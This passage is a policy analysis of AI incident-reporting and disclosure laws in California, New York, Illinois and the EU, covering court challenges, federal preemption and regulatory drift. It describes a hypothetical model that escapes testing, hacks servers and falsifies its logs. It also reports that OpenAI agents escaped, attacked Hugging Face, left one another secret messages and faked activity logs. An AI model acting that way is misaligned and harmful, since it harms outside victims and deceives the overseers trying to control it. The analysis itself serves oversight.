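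The EU defines a serious incident more broadly. The term covers a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, which can include damage far below $1 billion.

### One break-in under four laws

In a hypothetical example, a large developer is testing an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of the tests run on computers in New York, which matters because the state's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly there. On Monday 1 March 2027, the model escapes its test environment, breaks into a software company's servers and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $20 million. The software company phones the developer at noon on Wednesday. At noon on Friday,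 the developer's engineers discover that the model falsified its activity logs to hide the escape from them.

On Wednesday the developer does not have to report the break-in to any state. A cyberattack without human oversight is on the list of dangerous conduct, but the $20 million in damage is only 2 per cent of the $1 billion threshold. If the engineers had found nothing more, the developer would never have to report the break-in to the states.

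The falsified logs could change that on Friday. The engineers were testing the model's hacking skills, not its honesty, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not apply. But the developer must still decide whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and its lawyers may conclude that it didn't.

| | Clock starts | Report due | When the public could read about it |
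|---|---|---|---|
| California | Friday 5 March | Saturday 20 March | In the annual report for 2028 |
| New York | Friday 5 March | Monday 8 March | In the first annual report, due from January 2028 |
| Illinois | Friday 5 March | Monday 8 March | In the first annual report, due by January 2029 |
| EU, if the act applies | Wednesday 3 March | Monday 8 March, under the code | No set date |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to investigate before the deadline starts running. If the break-in had qualified as a critical safety incident and put lives at immediate risk, for instance by disabling hospital equipment, all three states would have required the developer to warn a suitable authority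 within 24 hours. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. If they do, California's longer deadline would matter little after 2026.

The EU column is the least certain because the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a wholly new model might fall outside it. If the developer was testing a further-trained version of a model it already sold in Europe, the duty probably applies, because the Commission treats later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Signatories to the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. Unlike the states' deadlines, this one starts whether or not there is evidence of deception.

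The public would learn little from the official reports. The states exempt individual incident reports from their public-records laws, and they combine the incidents and remove the names in their annual reports. A reader in early 2028 might learn that an unnamed developer had reported an incident involving deception. People would probably hear about the break-in much sooner from the software company, which may have to notify customers whose personal data the model copied. If the developer later released the model, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but the state laws don't explicitly require that summary to mention the break-in.

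Publishing a detailed report could show other attackers how the model got in, and a developer that expects publicity may be slower to decide that an incident must be reported. But secrecy means that few people outside government can use the reports, which was one weakness of President Biden's reporting requirement for the largest models.

### The first year in California

California's Office of Emergency Services has accepted incident reports from developers under SB 53 since January 2026, though it may not have received any. Until 2027, the act does not require the office to publish anything, and a public-records exemption prevents outsiders from obtaining the reports. For the law's first year, people outside government have therefore had no official way to learn how many incidents developers reported.

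Outsiders could compare companies' published frameworks with what the companies did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. Before 2026 the dispute would have been about a voluntary promise, but under SB 53 the attorney general could have taken it to court. The act doesn't allow a watchdog group to sue for the penalty.

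The larger test came in July 2026, in an attack much like the invented one. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes. It also notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

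SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called that a mistake. New York and Illinois had copied SB 53's definition before the attack, so their laws have the same gap.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). The complaint's caption cites two older state laws, the ban on unfair business practices and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The suit could still rely on SB 53, because a claim of unfair business practices can rest on a violation of another law. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek money from a developer that breaks its disclosure rules, but it doesn't offer the court order he also seeks under the older laws, which would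 require OpenAI to remove the danger.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the case could show whether a state can enforce a developer's voluntary safety statements through ordinary consumer law.

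Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). A broader definition of an incident would have helped, because it would have required OpenAI to give the state at least a short written account within 15 days of discovering the attack.

### California's plan to expand reporting

The attack quickly led to demands for a stronger law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November, two days after the attorney general's suit. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) links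 the recommendations to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

The recommendations would expand incident reporting and make companies prove that they can contain and shut down their models. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and gain the power to order emergency shutdowns. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Newsom has already signed two laws that could support the independent checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

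Fung and colleagues found the same pattern in sex-offender notification, where new incidents led legislators to widen an existing duty. California had an advantage over a state starting from nothing because it already had a statute to amend and an office to receive reports. A week earlier, Ziosi had also urged the state to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The expansion's effect will depend on the new definition, above all on whether it covers a break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion.

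California's emergency services office can't widen incident reporting itself, because SB 53 fixes the definition of an incident and lets the office write regulations only about equivalent federal rules. New York's office has broader power to add reporting requirements, so it could probably move faster. In California the legislature must act, and a bill that combined wider reporting with shutdown orders and limits on AI research would attract much stronger opposition than one about reporting alone. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide on any such bill.

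## Can courts or Congress remove state AI disclosure laws?

Federal courts can strike down a state's AI disclosure law, and Congress can override it. By late November 2026, neither had done so to the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. Of the legal arguments against such laws, the claim that they violate free speech has advanced furthest in court. On 18 November, the Ninth Circuit heard an appeal by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In Congress, the leading bill would replace much of what the three states require, though one of its sponsors now wants stronger state rules to stay in force.

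### When a government can compel a company to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose routine commercial facts, because of a case about an Ohio lawyer's advertisement. Philip Zauderer advertised to women harmed by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. He did not mention that losing clients might still have to pay court costs, which Ohio's rules required him to disclose.

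In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio disclosure requirement that covered only "factual and uncontroversial information" about a lawyer's terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment*. Courts apply one of two stricter tests to disclosures that do not qualify for the lenient test used in *Zauderer*.

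| Test | What the government must show | Where it usually applies |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | The duty is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome | Uncontroversial facts about a company's own goods or services |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Other commercial speech |
| Strict scrutiny | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Most other compelled speech, including opinions |

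The choice of test often decides the case. Disclosure duties usually survive the lenient test and rarely survive strict scrutiny.

In 2018 the Supreme Court made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but five justices in *NIFLA v. Becerra* refused to apply the test, partly because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and partly because abortion is controversial. *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019) interprets the ruling to mean that even an indisputable fact can lose the lenient test if its subject is controversial.

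The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, argues that the Supreme Court should go further and either confine *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising or overrule it. Either step would subject most AI disclosure laws to at least intermediate scrutiny, since few of them aim to correct misleading advertising.

### California's social media law

In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to another California reporting law, AB 587, in a suit brought by X Corp., which owns the former Twitter. The law required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to give statistics on the posts they had flagged in each category.

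In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reports required by California's AB 587 were not commercial speech and that the reporting requirement probably failed strict scrutiny, according to the court's summary. The judges reasoned that every company would have to reveal its opinions on contested policies, as the law professor Goldman explains in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*. A separate duty to publish terms of service stayed in force because X had not challenged it on appeal. In February 2025, California settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

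Making the reports numerical did not protect them, because a company had to decide what counted as hate speech before it could count the posts containing it.

Keeping disclosures confidential may not protect a law either. Weeks before the X ruling, the same court considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Businesses would have had to give the assessments to the attorney general on request, but not publish them. The court still found that the requirement "falls well short" of satisfying strict scrutiny, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

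### xAI's case against the training-data law

AB 2013 requires much less opinion from developers. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The act lists 12 topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. It has no size threshold, so it covers small developers.

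xAI sued three days before the act took effect. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets without compensation and imposing a duty too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the act against xAI during the lawsuit.

Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI had argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions by targeting their training data. Bernal found nothing in the act to support this, and gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on particular medical data.

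California won this ruling narrowly. Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but thought the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* too rarely outside misleading advertising for him to rely on it. Under intermediate scrutiny, xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not that it was likely to win. Later evidence could still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that a narrower law could achieve California's aim. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the trade secrets claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract.

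xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It wants strict scrutiny. California wants the lenient test, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief that argues for a relaxed standard whenever a law helps accurate information about products reach the public.

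*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Developers must still publish the summaries, and OpenAI and xAI have done so. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

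The appeal concerns only the injunction, but the test the judges choose will bind federal trial courts in nine western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes what might follow from each possible ruling. Strict scrutiny would put nearly every disclosure law at risk, including SB 53. Intermediate scrutiny would give companies better grounds to sue, and a state would need evidence that the reports it requires are useful. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague, or that it takes trade secrets, would probably do less damage to other laws.

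New York and Illinois are in other circuits, so courts there could disagree with the Ninth Circuit. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a company could use the same arguments against a federal disclosure law.

Two of California's supporters expect the state to win. One of them, Chris MacKenzie of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but that a loss for the state would rule out a whole method of regulation.

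### Which AI reports are safest in court

Requirements to disclose plain facts about a model are the easiest to defend in court. A developer can state where its data came from, when it released a version and how many operations it used in training without taking a position on anything. Requirements to disclose test results are nearly as easy to defend. If a model gave useful help in 12 of 200 attempts to get instructions for a weapon, that figure is either right or wrong. A requirement is harder to defend if the state chooses a test of something politically contested, such as bias.

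Incident reports are also mostly factual, because they describe what a model did, when, and who was harmed. But Bernal upheld AB 2013 for now because customers can use the summaries, and that reasoning fits confidential incident reports poorly because customers never see them. A state would instead have to argue that its officials need the information to protect the public. Governments have long required accident reports from industries such as aviation and car-making, and companies seldom challenge these requirements on free-speech grounds.

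Reporting requirements that call for a judgement about risk are the most vulnerable in court. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and experts disagree sharply about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A developer could compare these summaries with the assessments of harm to children that the Ninth Circuit rejected. California has a good argument that the children's law made companies judge what other people had written, while SB 53 concerns whether a developer's own product could help someone kill dozens of people. SB 53 also lets developers choose their methods and reach their own conclusions. No court has yet ruled on the comparison.

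Earlier disputes support this conclusion. In the conflict minerals case, the court removed a label but left the factual inquiries in place. In the appeal over California's climate laws, the judges focused their questions about SB 261 on its extensive and potentially controversial disclosures, according to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*.

### Can one state regulate a national product?

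The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify.

Critics say state AI laws impose this kind of burden. They argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't sensibly build another for California, so a California rule also governs the work of engineers in Texas. Fifty states could also impose conflicting requirements on the same model. The White House made a similar argument in March 2026 when it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. It called development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

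The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere, so farmers in other states faced most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders, but they did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers. All nine justices rejected a general rule of that kind.

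The producers also argued that the burden on trade outweighed the benefits to California, and lost five to four. But six justices would still let courts weigh burdens against benefits in some cases, so AI developers could make the same argument.

AI developers challenging a disclosure law would have a weaker case than the pork producers. Farmers had to rebuild barns, but a disclosure law does not require developers to change their models, and they can publish the same document for readers in every state. Their case would be stronger if states demanded incompatible reports, or reports on models with no connection to the state. New York's act avoids the second problem because it covers only models with a link to the state.

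### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

Congress can avoid these constitutional arguments by overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, because it has clear power to regulate a national industry. So far it has declined to use that power against state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of a budget bill. The Senate considered a version that tied the moratorium to broadband funding, but voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. Republican leaders were promoting similar language again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not pass it.

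President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

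The order left every state law in force. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but an executive order is only an instruction to federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts obey an international court's judgment, because Congress had not given him that power. An agency's regulation can override state law, but only within the authority Congress has given the agency. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal statute.

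The Justice Department's best-known court filings against state AI laws do not concern frontier-model disclosure. The department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which gives a judge the government's view without making the government a party to the case.

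Colorado retreated from its original AI act without a court ruling. In May 2026, with both suits pending, the state replaced the act with one based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the original act, so the lawsuits may not have caused the change.

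In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried another route, seeking comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. By then Colorado had repealed the law that the FTC used as its main example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory would also be difficult to apply to SB 53, which does not specify what developers' models must output.

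### From a three-year ban to a federal minimum

Only Congress can clearly override the state frontier laws, and the main proposal to do so changed twice in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

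Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said the draft would preempt AB 2013 and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have had similar federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the office defended ending AB 2013, arguing that the law burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

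The replacement duties would have been temporary too. Two of the draft's main sections would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress had then done nothing, the state laws could have applied again, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. But by then the states might have closed the offices that received the reports.

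The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

On 21 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general consumer law, protections for children, rules for companies that use AI or the states' own purchasing. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, now supports the bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the bill's preemption of state safeguards, and complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers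 would have no way to report violations.

The narrower bill would still cover the main subjects of SB 53 and its counterparts. After Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections, Trahan went further. Her 19 November plan calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than federal law does.

The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, so supporters will probably have to introduce a new version. A Democratic House could pass a bill that preserves stronger state laws, but the bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. The White House has instead asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

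### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

States can require more than a federal minimum, or floor, but not more than a federal maximum, or ceiling. The table shows how the choice between them would change the deadlines in the three state laws, and in a state with no law of its own, if Congress required developers to report serious incidents within ten days.

| State | Deadline in state law | Deadline with a federal minimum | Deadline with a federal maximum |
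|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 72 hours | 10 days |
| State with no law | None | 10 days | 10 days |

Deadlines are easier to compare than a law's other terms. If a state gave developers five days to report but covered only incidents in which someone died, its law would require faster reporting than the federal one but be much narrower. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare such laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and who decides which is more protective.

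Supporters of a single national rule say it would spare developers from tracking different deadlines, definitions and forms. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering clear standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to Capitol Releases. This argument is weaker while only three states have frontier laws and those laws are nearly identical. But a federal law would also protect people in states that never pass one, and it would be hard to repeal.

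Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a ceiling. The harm from a ceiling depends heavily on whether federal officials enforce the statute, because it would continue to displace state laws even if they did not. When EPA stopped collecting greenhouse gas reports on time, states could carry on with their own programmes because the federal rule had never displaced them. States would not have that backup under a ceiling on AI reporting.

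Congress has replaced a state disclosure law with a slower and weaker one before. On 1 July 2016, Vermont began requiring labels on food made with genetically modified ingredients. A federal law displaced Vermont's before the end of the month. The federal law let companies use a code on the packet instead of words, which shoppers had to scan with a phone, and companies did not have to comply until 2022.

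The present administration has given mixed signals about how it would enforce an AI law. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in September 2026 that new AI laws were unnecessary (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November, the Justice Department created a task force to coordinate its enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

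The FRONTIER Act has a partial safeguard against federal neglect. State attorneys general who opt in could seek its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). If California opted in, it could sue a developer that hid an incident even if the Justice Department did nothing. But states can enforce only duties that are in effect. If a reporting duty depended on a federal agency writing rules first, as it does under the cyber incident law, states could not enforce it until the agency finished them.

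## How can a disclosure law stop working without being repealed?

Even if California's AI disclosure law, SB 53, survives the courts and Congress, it could produce less information each year while its text stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker described this process, known as drift, in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He argued that Americans had become more exposed to job loss and illness, even though conservatives had failed to repeal the main social programmes, partly because the programmes had not adapted to changing risks. The federal minimum wage is a simpler example. It last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and inflation has since removed about a third of its purchasing power.

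Drift can happen without anyone planning it, but opponents of a policy can also cause it by blocking updates, which is easier than winning a vote for repeal. Hacker expected drift where a policy is hard to amend and the officials who run it have little freedom to adapt it. SB 53 fits that description because the statute itself sets the main definitions, so officials can't narrow them to weaken the law or update them to keep it current.

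### When the computing threshold falls behind

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

Counting later training does not close the gap. SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but Anthropic's figure includes them too, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post thought Anthropic's largest models might still exceed the threshold. SB 53's definition also doesn't mention the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which the EU's AI Act counts.

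Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it must produce transparency and incident reports only for its frontier models. Anthropic has published system cards for its main Claude models anyway, so users have probably lost little so far. But the cards are voluntary for models below the threshold, and Anthropic could shorten them or stop publishing them without breaking the law's reporting rules.

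Outsiders can't easily tell which models California's SB 53 covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that analysts estimated a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. But Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the state adopted it. Kaplan says public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high.

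The threshold will probably miss more models as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The table shows how much computation a developer would need, at that rate and at a slower one, to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year | If it grows threefold a year |
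|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A model with the same capability would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 15 months at the faster rate, or about 25 months at the slower rate.

How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If lawmakers want reports only on the models that lead the field, they can let models that merely match older capabilities go unreported. If they want reports on any model that could help someone make a weapon, they have to lower the threshold as training gets cheaper. In its SB 53 findings, the legislature leans towards the first aim but accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks.

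Lawmakers could use something other than computation, though each option has its own weakness.

| Threshold | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Developers can predict it before training | Misses efficient models |
| Capability | Closest to the actual danger | Developers know the result only after testing |
| Training cost | Spares cheap research projects | Misses more models as training gets cheaper |
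| Company revenue or research spending | Easier to check, and can cover all of a company's models | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |

SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a threshold that combined 10^26 training operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The cost test would not have stopped the drift, because better algorithms also reduce the cost of reaching a given capability. Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

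SB 53 includes a process for updating its definitions. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature every year, but these take effect only if the legislature acts on them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The first two criteria favour a computing threshold over a capability test. The department stopped taking public comments at the end of May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and six months before Kaplan published Anthropic's figures.

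An outsider could check whether the law's coverage is shrinking by counting, each year, how many of the ten highest-scoring models it requires a transparency report for. If the number falls, the legislature could apply the duties to every large developer's most capable models, however much computation they used. It could also let an agency lower the threshold by regulation but not raise it, so that a later administration could not use that power to exempt companies. Developers would then be less sure in advance which models the law covered, and some smaller ones would have to hire compliance staff. The reports themselves need not take much work, judging by the Commerce Department's estimate for those it proposed in 2024.

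### When companies comply but users learn little

Some laws permit vague reports from the start, but reports can also get vaguer as companies learn how little they can write without a penalty. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as risk testing and cybersecurity. The New York State Senate text requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 says the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. SB 53 does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a promise to use "appropriate testing" is probably too vague to be false.

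Companies can also redact much of what a disclosure law still requires them to publish. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. Anthropic took part voluntarily, but SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents it requires. They must keep the full text for five years, but no official has to check whether the redactions were necessary.

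Even a complete report may not contain what its users need. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe three fallacies in laws on AI training data, each a gap between what lawmakers expect and what happens:

- Specification gap: the information that the law requires is not enough to achieve the law's purpose.
- Enforcement gap: officials lack the means to make sure that the disclosures are accurate.
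- Impact gap: companies publish the information, but they don't change their practices and the public understands little more than before.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court, illustrates the specification gap. It requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes copyrighted material. For a large model the answer is almost certainly yes, but that doesn't tell a novelist whether the developer used her book. She would need a way to search the data for a particular text, which Shen and colleagues call membership access, and the law doesn't require developers to provide one. OpenAI's summary probably complies with the act, though it describes only broad kinds of source, such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users, and does not list individual works.

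Enforcement is difficult because a trained model reveals little about its data. A model can learn from a book without ever reproducing a passage, so a novelist can't determine by questioning it whether her book was used, or whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that officials may have to rely on complaints from data workers, suppliers and others who know that a disclosure is wrong.

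An expert can check for empty compliance by reading several companies' reports with the names removed. If she can't tell the reports apart, or can't use them to say which model is riskier, they are probably too general. Lawmakers could then require specific facts, such as how many times a model gave useful help with a weapon and in how many attempts. They could also require the version tested, since developers can change a model without announcing it. But required tests go out of date, and developers may train their models to pass them. A search tool for training data would cost more, because companies would have to build and maintain it, and it could expose trade secrets.

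### When incidents go unreported

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the definition of an incident, which excluded the attack on Hugging Face, is circular as well as narrow. The report is supposed to help officials decide what to investigate, but a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what that implies about risk, until somebody has investigated. On 10 August 2026, a state official told legislators that the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Mission Local. Later that month, outside researchers reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A short report in July could have prompted officials to ask for those logs.

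A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to notice this one. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Because California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring has longer to report than one that monitors carefully.

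Workplace injuries suggest how large the shortfall could be. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared the official US injury survey with workers' compensation claims and other records in Michigan. The survey missed 61 per cent of the cases in those records, and an estimated 68 per cent of all cases, including those that no record contained. Since 2015 employers have also had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within 24 hours if a worker loses a limb or goes into hospital because of an accident at work. They reported 10,388 severe injuries in the first year, but the agency thought they might have failed to report half or more of all such injuries.

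AI developers differ from most employers in ways that could make reporting better or worse. There are only a few large developers, and their lawyers know the rules, while a small building firm may never have heard of the 24-hour deadline. But a company may never learn that an AI model broke into its servers, whereas a worker knows when he has broken his arm. In July only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Meta later disclosed an incident, and Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

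Officials can estimate how many incidents they are missing by comparing two lists, as Rosenman's team did. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year, and victims, journalists and auditors separately find ten. If four of those ten are among the 20, companies have reported about 40 per cent of incidents, which implies a total of 50. The true total is probably higher, because spectacular incidents are likely to appear on both lists. In California, only the state could make this comparison, because the public can't see the reports.

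SB 53 also has no general duty to report near misses, such as an escaping model that engineers stop before it reaches another company. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots and others to report near misses. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

Unreleased models are even harder to track. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. But it sets no minimum standard for the assessment, and Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty gives companies an incentive to assess less.

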